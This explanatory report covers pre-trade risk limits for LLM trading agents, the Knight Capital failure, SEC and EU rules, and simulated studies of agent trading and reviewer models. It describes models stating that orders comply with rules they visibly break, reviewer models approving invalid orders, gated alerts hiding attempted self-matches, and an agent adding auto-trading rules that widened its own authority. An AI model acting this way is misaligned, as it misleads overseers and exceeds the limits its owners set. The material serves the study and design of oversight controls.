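Pre-trade limits are the last checks on an order before it goes to the market. They compare numbers, such as the order's price and size and the account's current holdings. A cap on each order does not limit the total across orders, so the owner also needs a limit that adds the orders up.

Trading firms used these limits on ordinary software long before language models could trade, and US and EU law require them. The evidence on how language models behave under them is much newer and comes from simulated markets.

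### What each limit stops

Suppose the chipmaker's shares trade at $101 and the agent normally buys 50 at a time, for $5,050. The settings in this table are made up, but the types of limit are standard.

| Limit | Example setting | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | $6,000 per order | An order for 500 shares instead of 50 | Twenty orders for 50 shares |
| Price band | Within 3% of the market price | An offer to pay $120 a share | A purchase at a market price that a hoax has pushed up |
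| Total exposure | $12,000 in any one company | The third order for 50 shares | The first two |
| Order rate | 10 orders an hour | A loop that repeats one order all morning | The first ten repeats |
| Self-matching | No trades against the account's own orders | Buying at $101 while the account's own offer to sell at $101 is waiting | The same trade through a second account |
| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones | Every order after someone uses it | Shares the account has already bought |

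A self-match usually just wastes fees. A deliberate one can make a share look more actively traded than it is, so regulators treat self-matches as a possible sign of manipulation.

None of these limits stops a first purchase of 50 shares because of a fake story. They only keep the mistake from growing.

### Six small orders in place of a large one

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, built a simulated exchange for testing limits on trading agents. About 10 lots (units of trading) normally wait at the best price on each side of the market. Their per-order rule rejects any order for more than twice that amount at a set price. It therefore blocks a single order for 60 lots but allows six orders for 10 lots at the same price, which put the same total into the market. With a cap of 20 lots on everything the account has waiting on one side, the third small order is rejected.

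A limit on total exposure works the same way, but it has to count orders that haven't filled yet. If $H$ is the value of the shares the account holds, $O$ is the value of its open purchase orders and $v$ is the value of the new order, the gate should accept the new order only if

$$H + O + v \le L.$$

With a limit $L$ of $12,000, the first two $5,050 orders pass and the third fails, because it would bring the total to $15,150. If the gate leaves out $O$ and the agent sends twenty orders before any fills, all twenty pass. The gate also has to add each order to $O$ as it accepts it, or two orders that arrive together could both pass against the same old total.

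According to *A Return to Modesty* (2010), a note on the US rules by the law firm WilmerHale, a broker may in appropriate cases use a reasonable model to count unfilled orders at less than their full value, since many will never fill. For a small account with one agent, counting these orders in full is simpler and safer.

### How Knight Capital turned 212 orders into four million trades

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million while processing 212 small customer orders. No AI was involved, but Knight had no check on the total of the orders its system sent.

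The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes an incomplete update to Knight's order router, which split each customer order (the parent) into smaller child orders and sent those to the exchanges. To prepare for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote router code that reused an old flag. That flag had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards. In July 2012, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one.

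When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that the exchanges had already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. It ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

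That is roughly 19,000 trades for each customer order, at an average of about 100 shares per trade. A cap on the size of each order would probably have stopped very few of them. Knight did have several controls, but none stopped the flood:

| What Knight had | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on customer orders | They ran before the router, which created the faulty orders |
| A price band of 9.5% | It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened |
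| A $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades collected | It had no link to the software that sent orders |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They left out orders that hadn't filled |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| 97 automatic emails about the error before the opening | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |

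Either of two simple checks would have stopped most of the damage at Knight. One compares the number of shares a router has bought for a customer with the number the customer ordered. The other compares the account's total position with its $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic link between that limit and the router would have stopped the orders almost at once.

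While looking for the fault, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and orders arriving there then set off Power Peg too. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

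An LLM trading system should check orders after the last piece of code that can create or change them, as well as before the execution component. If that component spreads a purchase over five minutes, the earlier check covers the whole purchase but none of the smaller orders it is split into. Keeping the model away from the broker doesn't remove the need for the later check, because the last piece of code can be ordinary deterministic code, as it was at Knight.

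### Why the broker must control its own limits

The rule that Knight broke, SEC Rule 15c3-5, had applied since July 2011. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* reprints the text. A broker must have controls designed to reject

- orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, added up for each customer and for the whole firm;
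- orders that exceed price or size limits, either singly or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates;
- orders for securities that the customer may not trade.

The rule requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for customers that are themselves registered brokers. Such a customer can take over particular regulatory checks by written contract if it knows more about the end client. The credit, capital, price and size limits always stay with the broker. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that all the controls comply with the rule.

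A broker therefore can't meet this duty by pointing to a gate in the customer's software, however good it is.

The rule protects the account owner less than it may seem to, because these financial limits exist to control the broker's exposure. Suppose a customer with $100,000 in cash means to buy 50 shares, but the agent orders 500 for $50,500. The customer has enough cash, so the order may well be within the broker's credit threshold, and a size limit meant to catch errors across thousands of customers may be far higher. An owner for whom a mistaken order of that size would be a disaster needs a tighter limit, such as the spending caps that Coinbase lets customers set.

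Brokers also make mistakes with the limits they have. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists faults found at firms, including leaving some order types out of the price checks, setting unreasonable capital thresholds, and relying on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work. A broker that buys its connection for AI agents from a vendor could easily make the same mistake with that vendor's controls.

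### RTS 6 and what ESMA expects of AI

EU law specifies the controls in more detail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade with algorithms to have price bands, maximum order values and volumes, and a cap on the number of messages they send to an exchange. Firms must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it. They also need a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This throttle would probably have stopped Power Peg early.

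RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, which it defines as the ability to cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders immediately. This doesn't close the positions the firm already holds. At Knight, a kill switch and a block on new orders would have stopped the buying, but Knight would still have owned everything it had bought by then. Cancelling every order can also add risk, because it removes any stop orders protecting the account's holdings. The regulation separately requires firms to plan how they will manage their remaining orders and positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

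In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained how it interprets these requirements in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing is not binding, but national regulators will probably use it when they inspect firms. ESMA expects every firm to have "hard blocks", meaning limits that traders cannot override themselves or get around by slicing a blocked order into smaller ones. It also expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the children, partly to catch loops in the software. Knight lacked a very similar check.

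ESMA says a firm should consider the risks of AI when setting its limits, even if the AI only produces the trading signal and conventional software sends the order. It names generative AI as an example. It also says firms should watch for small changes that add up to a large, untested change in what a model does. STEWARD's quarterly additions to its own prompts could add up in this way.

ESMA counts a trade as algorithmic if an algorithm chose its price, size or timing, even when a trader has to authorize it. Software that only informs a trader of an opportunity doesn't count, as long as no algorithm then carries out the trade. RTS 6's rules on algorithmic trading therefore wouldn't apply to an investment firm whose analysts read a model's briefing and write their own orders, but they would seem to apply if the firm's traders click "approve" on a typed proposal that specifies 50 shares.

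Private investors are not investment firms, so RTS 6 doesn't apply to them directly. A firm that gives a client direct electronic access to an exchange must apply its own limits to that client's orders. These are separate from any limits the client has, and only the firm may change them. ESMA lets each firm choose the numerical limits and suggests none for AI.

### Two Claude models behind a gate

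Nandi and colleagues tested how limits affect a language model's trading. In November 2026, they reported on 1,680 simulated sessions with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute during each 12-minute session, the model received the current prices, the waiting orders, its own trades and the reason any order was rejected, then replied with new orders.

In half of the sessions, the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply, and neither model broke any of the study's conduct rules in this task. In the other half, the model had to act as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the difference between the two prices. A market maker can easily trade with itself when prices move and it updates its orders on one side before the other.

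The table covers the market-making task. The last column is the smaller of the amounts the model bought and sold, on average.

| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-match | Lots traded on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5, task only | Full | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5, with a reminder about conduct | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
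| Sonnet 5.5, with a reminder about conduct | Full | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku 5.5, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku 5.5, task only | Full | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku 5.5, with a reminder about conduct | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku 5.5, with a reminder about conduct | Full | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

Every conduct alert in the study was a self-match. The gate removed them all, but it also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15 per cent across both prompts. Most of that reduction probably came from the gate's other rules. Of the 89 orders the gate rejected, 63 broke a rule against having orders at three or more prices on one side, 16 would have matched the model's own orders, and 9 exceeded the cap on the total. An owner who only wanted to prevent self-matches could drop the rule about price levels and would probably lose much less trading.

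The one-sentence reminder worked fairly well on Sonnet and didn't clearly reduce trading. Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder, and adding it reduced trading by 2.8 lots with no detectable benefit. A developer would have to test a reminder like this again after every change of model, whereas the gate blocks self-matches whichever model sends the orders.

The study has a small Sonnet sample and used one wording for each prompt. The researchers also switched off the models' extended thinking, and a model using it might check its waiting orders more carefully. The rates describe these two models in an artificial market and don't show how often agents match their own orders on real exchanges.

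### Why zero alerts were guaranteed

The gate rejects any order that would produce a self-match, and the detector counts self-matches among completed trades. With the gate on, the count had to be zero whatever the model did, so the table is not evidence that Sonnet behaved better.

The same thing can happen with less obvious rules. Another of the study's detectors looks for groups of orders near the best price that the account cancels after trading on the opposite side, a pattern that can indicate an attempt to mislead other traders. It raises an alert only if the group adds up to at least $k = 3$ times the normal depth of the market. The gate allows at most $m = 2$ times. If $d$ is the greatest depth at the time any order in the group went in, then

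$$\text{group total} \le m\,d < k\,d.$$

After the gate accepts an order, the order can only shrink, through trades or cancellations, so the total can never reach the alert level. Neither an honest agent nor one trying hard to mislead the market would trigger this kind of alert.

Sonnet still sent 16 orders that would have traded against its own orders, even though the gate returned a reason with each rejection. An owner who kept only the alerts would see no sign of these attempts, and the problem could return immediately if the owner moved the agent to a broker without self-match prevention. To learn how a model behaves, a developer has to log the orders it attempts, or run it without the gate in a simulation, where mistakes lose no money.

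Even alerts from ungated trading can miss some order patterns. Nandi and colleagues found that an automated search could discover patterns that their conduct rules didn't flag.

### When a limit blocks the way out

Limits restrict some traders far more than others. Nandi and colleagues also ran simple scripted traders through the gate. Two scripts that bought shares gradually lost nothing under the cap of twice the normal depth. A market-making script constantly replaced its orders, and its volume in an hour-long session fell by three quarters, from about 301 lots to 74. It kept triggering a throttle in the gate that rejected new orders once the account had cancelled more than 90 per cent of its recent ones.

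Small changes in a setting can also matter a lot. When the researchers halved the cap to 10 lots, a script that always quoted 12 lots couldn't trade at all. But trading less doesn't always hurt the owner. Under the 20-lot cap, a slower market maker traded 31 per cent less and held smaller positions, but its profit didn't detectably change. For an investor whose agent buys 50 shares now and then, sensible limits should cost almost nothing.

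The more serious danger is that a limit can stop an account from reducing its risk. The throttle always allowed cancellations but rejected everything else, including market orders. An agent that had cancelled too many orders could not have sold a holding while its price fell.

Exempting sales that reduce a position, as Coinbase does when an agent closes one, solves part of this, but the code has to identify them correctly. Suppose the account holds $x$ shares, has open orders to sell $s$ of them, and wants to sell $q$ more. The new order can't take the account below zero if

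$$q + s \le x.$$

If an account holds 83 shares and a stop order is waiting to sell all 83, an order to sell even one more share fails the test. If the agent sold 83 shares and the stop order then filled as well, the account would be short 83 shares. Before the agent can sell, the software has to cancel the stop order and wait for the broker to confirm the cancellation, which leaves the holding unprotected for a moment. With options, the test has to cover the whole position, because selling the protective put from a spread looks like a reduction but makes the possible loss much larger.

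Price bands can also stop an owner from selling. If bad news overnight cuts the chipmaker's share price from $101 to $85, a 3 per cent band around yesterday's price rejects any sell order that buyers would realistically accept. A band around the latest price allows the sale but gives little protection if that price results from an error or a panic.

No limit will suit every case, so RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its limits have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorized it. FINRA similarly expects brokers to document why they adjusted a credit or capital threshold and to make sure temporary changes are reversed. The owner of a small account could copy both ideas by raising a limit by hand for one sale, through a login the agent can't use, and having the software restore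 the old limit as soon as the sale completes.

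## Checking by a second model and from independent records

A trade can satisfy limits on size, price and exposure even if the reasons for it are false. Many designs use a second language model to check those reasons, such as STEWARD's Risk Manager or the risk debaters in TradingAgents.

The Federal Reserve's guidance for banks, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), calls this kind of review "effective challenge". Under the guidance, reviewers should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made. A reviewing model can have that standing if the software holds every order until the model replies, but independence is harder to achieve.

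The reviewer first needs information that the strategy component didn't supply. If it reads only the proposal and the summary behind it, it has little chance of detecting that the chipmaker's contract is fake. With access to the company's filings or the original news feed, it could at least find that they don't mention the contract. It also needs a different incentive, because a prompt that rewards profit can push it towards the same trades as the strategy component. Finally, its errors must not coincide with the strategy component's, and researchers have measured how often different models' errors do.

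### How often two models make the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 fake stories reach a trading system. The strategy component accepts 100 of them, and the reviewer would accept 50 if it checked all 1,000. If their errors are independent, only 5 stories get past both. If the strategy component also accepts every fake story the reviewer would accept, all 50 get through.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

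$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In their tests, the correlation between models' written answers was about 0.25. At that level, about 21 of the 1,000 stories get past both models. The reviewer is still worth having, because it stops 79 of the 100 stories that fooled the strategy component. But about four times as many stories get through as would if the two models' errors were independent.

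Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false statements. They also read the models' judgements from their internal activity, and used those readings to test the common advice to pick a reviewer from a different family. With one method of reading, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so an owner would probably gain more from choosing an accurate reviewer than from choosing one from a different family.

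*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, however, that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. For example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two.

Stronger models also fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, which is 5.2 per cent of the total and more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote among the models could have produced a right answer to any of those 17.

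Adding reviewers therefore helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

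independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Some of these "errors" are on sentences that people also disagree about, but the pattern appears on clearer questions as well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model.

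Choosing models that behave differently from one another helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers in pairs, since answers that compress well together share more structure. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen for their differences were wrong about a tenth less often than votes by equally capable groups.

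None of these studies tested trades, where a planted article could add to the errors that models already share from training.

An owner can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error. The same test would work on a claim that a contract raises a company's revenue. But it can't detect the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is the more likely result of a convincing fake.

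### Orders that contradict their own explanations

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, first published in August 2026) studies trading and reviewing together. Its simulator keeps separate records of the trader's explanation, the order it attempts, what the rule-checking code does with the order, and the evidence that a monitoring model receives. Because these records are separate, researchers can see when a model describes a rule correctly and then breaks it.

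In each session, a model has $100,000 and one stock to trade, and makes three decisions a day for ten days. The price jumps about 15 per cent on day 4 and drops about 15 per cent on day 7, so that the price rules take effect. Luo and colleagues varied the market's rules, the trader's objective and its persona (conservative or aggressive).

| Model | Orders rejected | Orders that broke a market rule | Sessions with no orders | Orders rejected, aggressive persona only |
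|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 42.5% | 14.6% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 11.5% | 10.7% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 17.2% | 28.8% |

The rates are averages across sessions, and a session with no orders counts as zero rejections. This lowers the rate for GPT-6 Astra, which placed no orders in 85 per cent of its conservative sessions. With the aggressive persona, all three models traded in every completed session, and Claude Fable's rate was slightly lower than Astra's. Kimi's figures are less certain because it completed only 116 of its 150 sessions. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed too few sessions for an overall average.

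Some rejections were partly due to the standard prompt, which left out details such as how many shares the account had bought that day. But when Luo and colleagues supplied those details, the rejection rates of Astra and Claude Fable hardly changed.

The objective in the prompt seemed to matter more. When the goal was good returns within the rules, the code rejected 6.9 per cent of Astra's orders and 7.2 per cent of Claude Fable's. When maximum profit was the only goal, it rejected 14.1 and 13.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the price paths also differed between these sessions, but it is still a reason to keep the trader's profit target out of the reviewer's prompt.

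A model's explanation does little to guarantee that its order follows the rules, as one order from an earlier run with DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. The simulated Chinese market allowed prices to move at most 10 per cent from the previous close of $102.30, so the upper limit was $112.53, but the stock's price was $118.10. The model noted that the stock had surged 15.4 per cent, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", yet it tried to sell 900 shares at that price and said the order "complies with all regulatory constraints".

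The code rejected the order because its price was outside the allowed band. It also found that the account had bought 100 of the shares that day and could not resell them until the next day. The prompt had omitted this detail, but the numbers given to the model clearly showed the price breach.

Stating the market rules in the prompt reduced violations but did not eliminate them. DeepSeek V4 Pro broke a rule in 10.0 per cent of its orders when the prompt included the rules, and in 21.7 per cent when Luo and colleagues removed them.

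### What the reviewer should read

Luo and colleagues next tested whether a second model would catch such orders. They took 256 orders from DeepSeek V4 Pro's sessions, half accepted by the code and half rejected, and asked four models whether each order should go through. They gave every reviewer the rules, the account's state and the order, and in three of the four versions of the test they also included the trader's reasons. The table shows the share of invalid orders that each reviewer accepted.

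| Reviewer | No reasons | Trader's reasons | Reasons and a checklist | Reasons and the code's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

Claude Fable accepted 8 of the 128 invalid orders without seeing the trader's reasons and 19 after reading them. With the checklist, it accepted 2. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were 3 to 15 percentage points for the increase with the reasons and 7 to 20 for the reduction with the checklist. For the other three reviewers, the effects of the reasons and the checklist were small enough to be due to chance.

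Every version of the prompt already instructed the reviewer to treat the trader's reasons only as a claim to check, but this general warning was not enough for Claude Fable. The more specific checklist required the reviewer to compare the order with the available cash, the holdings, the price band and several other limits, and to check each factual statement in the reasons against the account data. Using the checklist without showing the reviewer the reasons might work even better, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

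The reviewers weren't simply rejecting everything. None of them wrongly refused more than 2 of the 128 valid orders in any version.

Nearly all the errors were on orders that the account didn't have the cash or shares to cover. Claude Fable accepted 6 of these 32 orders without the reasons, 18 with them and 1 with the checklist. No reviewer accepted an order that broke the price band or the rule on same-day resale. Code can reliably check an order against a cash balance, so a reviewing model is better used for questions that code can't answer, such as whether the news supports the trade. This study doesn't show how well a reviewer would answer those questions.

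DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepted 14.2 per cent of the invalid orders even after it had seen the code reject them. If its approval could have overridden the code, those orders would have gone ahead. A reviewing model should therefore only be able to block orders, which also limits the damage if an attacker compromises it.

A reviewer can also check completed trades and cancelled orders for signs of manipulation. Luo and colleagues gave the same four models 900 labelled records from simulated markets. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of alerts that were right with the share of real cases found. When they replaced account names that hinted at each account's role with neutral ones, the scores fell by 8 to 18 points, although the records were otherwise unchanged. The best model then scored 70.9 per cent, compared with 70.0 for a set of fixed rules and 89.2 for a simple statistical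 classifier.

The classifier had an advantage because it had learned from 900 labelled examples built from the same patterns, while the language models had none. But the effect of the names suggests that reassuring labels on the accounts or agents in a log could mislead a reviewer.

### Records that the agent can't change

A reviewer's verdict is also text written by a model, so it needs something firmer to rest on. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks evidence about an agent much as an auditor would. From weakest to strongest, the levels are:

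1. the agent's own reasons and stated confidence;
2. internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and memory;
3. rerunning the decision, or testing the agent under stress;
4. inspecting the inside of the model;
5. confirmation from outside, such as a broker's or an exchange's records.

The level also depends on who can edit the record. A log that an agent can rewrite counts only as the agent's own account, however detailed it is.

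The survey illustrates this with an invented trade in NVIDIA shares. On day 1, a trading agent receives an altered headline announcing an upgrade and records the company's outlook as positive. The agent buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders another 1,000 on day 5. The second order passes a check against a 3,000-share limit, and the head of the trading desk approves it. On day 9, a loss prompts a review.

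The survey lists ten kinds of record, or signals, that could help the reviewer. They appear here in the survey's order, from most to least often recorded in published research.

| Signal | What it would show about the NVIDIA trade |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent expected the upgrade to raise the price and was "90 per cent" confident |
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline arrived on day 1, but the original feed never carried it |
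| Model version and settings | Which model and prompt produced each order |
| Messages between agents | The analyst agent passed the belief to the trader agent |
| Evaluation over time | Earlier calls made with 90 per cent confidence were right 60 per cent of the time |
| State and memory | The agent stored the belief on day 1 and used it on days 3 and 5 |
| Order linked to intent | The day 5 order came from that belief and passed the limit check |
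| Human intervention | Who approved the day 5 order |
| External records | The broker held 2,800 shares for the account, while the agent's own books showed 3,000 |
| Replay on identical inputs | Whether the agent makes the same decision with and without the headline |

With these records, the reviewer can trace the loss back to the orders, the orders to the stored belief, and the belief to the headline. The reviewer can then work forwards from the belief to find both NVIDIA orders and confirm that a bond trade on day 4 was unrelated to it. The broker's statement reveals a second fault, which is that the agent never corrected its books when only 800 of the last 1,000 shares were bought.

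The limit check and the human approval worked as designed, but neither addressed the problem. A reviewing model could have caught it on day 1, before any money moved, by comparing the headline with the original feed. Records alone explain the loss only after it has happened, but they can stop the same belief from causing a third purchase.

No study in the survey kept enough information to reconstruct a single decision. The survey's test requires five things: the time-stamped inputs, the reasoning, the link from the order to its intent, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The closest studies, such as Alpha Arena, kept three of these. Alpha Arena kept the first three. The survey calls its results provisional because one person coded the studies, often from summaries. The results also cover only published research, and trading firms may keep better records in private.

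Rerunning a decision is not a conclusive check. The survey describes an experiment that reran financial agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. The strongest models gave the same result only 50 to 96 per cent of the time, while some small models were almost perfectly consistent but got just 20 to 42 per cent of the answers right. If a rerun gives a different answer, the cause may be chance, a changed input or an update to the model by its supplier. Telling these causes apart requires a record of the inputs and the model version.

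### Finding the agent that caused a loss

When a team of agents fails, someone also has to work out which agent made the mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this from the logs. They collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

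These were general tasks, not trades. The models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which are now old, and newer models may well do better. But an owner trying to remove a false belief from an agent's memory needs to know the step more than the agent's name. If the software had recorded which belief each order used, the owner could find the step by following a link, with little need for a model's judgement.

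The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes an auditing agent in which ordinary code keeps the records, reruns decisions and compares the trading agent's books with the broker's. A language model with read-only access drafts findings, each citing the records behind it, and a person signs them off. The survey also recommends that the auditing model come from a different family than the trading model. Using a different family did little to reduce shared errors in Gorbett and colleagues' tests, so most of the auditor's independence would have to come from the records. The survey suggests testing the design by planting known faults and counting how many of the affected decisions the auditor finds, but nobody has done this yet.

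### What bank guidance leaves out

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced US banks' main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. A footnote in the new version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance doesn't cover trading agents built on language models. Its definition of a model also leaves out simple rule-based software, so it probably doesn't cover a basic gate that checks those agents either.

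In the same footnote, the regulators still expect a bank to use its own risk management to determine suitable controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance isn't enforceable, and it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the regulators promised to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI, "in the near future".

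Other countries' rules differ in scope. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that the UK's principles already apply to AI models that inform business decisions, and that Canada's will from May 2027. US record-keeping rules require brokers to store electronic records either in a form that can't be altered or with a trail that can recreate the original. These rules cover the firm's books, but they don't settle whether an agent's prompts, retrieved news and changes to its memory count as records the firm must keep.

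## Human approval and control over the system's own rules

In many of these systems a person has the final say over individual orders or over changes to the rules that produce them. *AllPath*, a paper from October 2026, describes an LLM trading agent that could propose changes to its own trading rules. The agent ran on a paper-trading account. At first a person had to approve each change from its nightly review, and later it ran without that approval. The operator rejected proposals that had passed every automatic check, but took days to notice a serious fault that the screens didn't show.

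### From a rule to an approved order

AllPath keeps each strategy in a text file with four parts: a thesis explaining why the account should hold the share, rules such as "sell everything below $170", an authorization level, and a status. During market hours, ordinary code checks each active strategy's rules against live prices every 15 to 60 minutes.

When a price triggers a rule, the authorization level determines what happens next. At "notify", the software only tells the operator. At "confirm", it puts an order in an approval queue. At "auto", it trades on rules marked "hard" without anyone's approval. The operator can also ask a chat agent to propose an order, which joins the same queue. The chat agent can't place orders or approve anything, including its own proposals.

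Every order must also pass a risk gate that caps its value and the number of trades per day. The gate also limits option purchases, but its value caps never block closing an option position.

The operator approves orders on a web page or through a link in a notification. Each link covers one decision, expires after 24 hours and works only once, so someone who intercepted a notification could approve at most that one item. If the chat agent revises a draft strategy, the link to the older draft stops working.

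### A nightly review that cannot trade

After the market closes, a separate session of the agent reviews the day. Code first gives it a briefing with the day's trades, their actual prices and the full text of every strategy. The agent then has up to 12 rounds by default to look things up before it writes a report. It has no tool for placing orders, approving proposals or editing strategy files. It can save notes that later sessions read, but it can change a strategy only by proposing a revision.

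Code applies a revision only if the file hasn't changed since the agent read it, the version number goes up, and the revision changes only the thesis and the rules. The last condition prevents the agent from changing its own authority. The agent may tighten a stop or add a purchase rule, but it can't move a strategy from "confirm" to "auto" or switch off its monitoring. Only the operator can change the risk gate's caps. STEWARD protects its core rules in a similar way.

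Suppose the agent reports that a strategy's last ten trades all made money and asks to run it without approval. The agent chose those trades and wrote the report, and a rising market could have produced the same record. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that evidence an agent can produce itself should never raise the upper limit on what it may do. In their design, the user sets a ceiling $B$, the set of all effects the agent may ever cause. If the system proposes authority $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ at time $t$, the agent gets only

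$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B,$$

the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling. The system can reduce the agent's authority freely and, given suitable evidence, raise it again within $B$. Only the user can replace $B$. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent then can't exceed the ceiling, provided that the checking code sees every action, correctly judges its effects and is out of the agent's reach. They don't test the design on a running system.

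Two other works reach the same conclusion about agents that improve themselves. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that approval of an update stay with an authority that the update can't modify. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) states that "creating capabilities must not confer authority". For example, an agent that writes itself a tool for trading options shouldn't gain permission to trade them by doing so.

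AllPath's freeze has a gap because the agent can still use its existing authority in new ways. If a strategy is already on "auto", a hard rule that the agent adds can trade without approval. In *AuthorityLens*'s terms, $m$ is then 1 whenever the agent's revisions also apply automatically. This probably happened on 31 August, when the nightly review gave four strategies a rule for salvaging options, since AllPath's format lets only automatic, hard rules place option orders. The risk gate would still have capped the orders.

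Zhang and Zhang also argue that a permission can become out of date when the agent changes, for instance when its owner switches to a different model. Their design suspends the permission if the user didn't allow for that kind of change. In AllPath, the model's name is just a setting, so a strategy on "auto" would presumably stay on "auto" after a switch.

### Six proposals with approval and 56 without

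From 11 to 27 August 2026, every revision from the nightly review needed the operator's approval. From that evening until 2 October, those that passed the code's checks took effect immediately, but revisions proposed through the chat agent still needed approval.

| Source of the revision | Proposed | Applied | Rejected | Replaced by a newer draft | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, with approval | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8.8 hours (median) |
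| Nightly review, without approval | 56 | 56 | 0 | 0 | About 2 minutes |
| Chat agent, with approval (same five weeks) | 57 | 53 | 1 | 3 | Not reported |

The first approved revision corrected a serious mistake. One strategy's rules were supposed to stop further purchases once a holding reached, for example, 12 per cent of the account. The rules compared the holding with 12, but the system stored 12 per cent as 0.12. Every possible holding was below 12, so the limit never applied. The agent identified the mismatch and proposed the right units.

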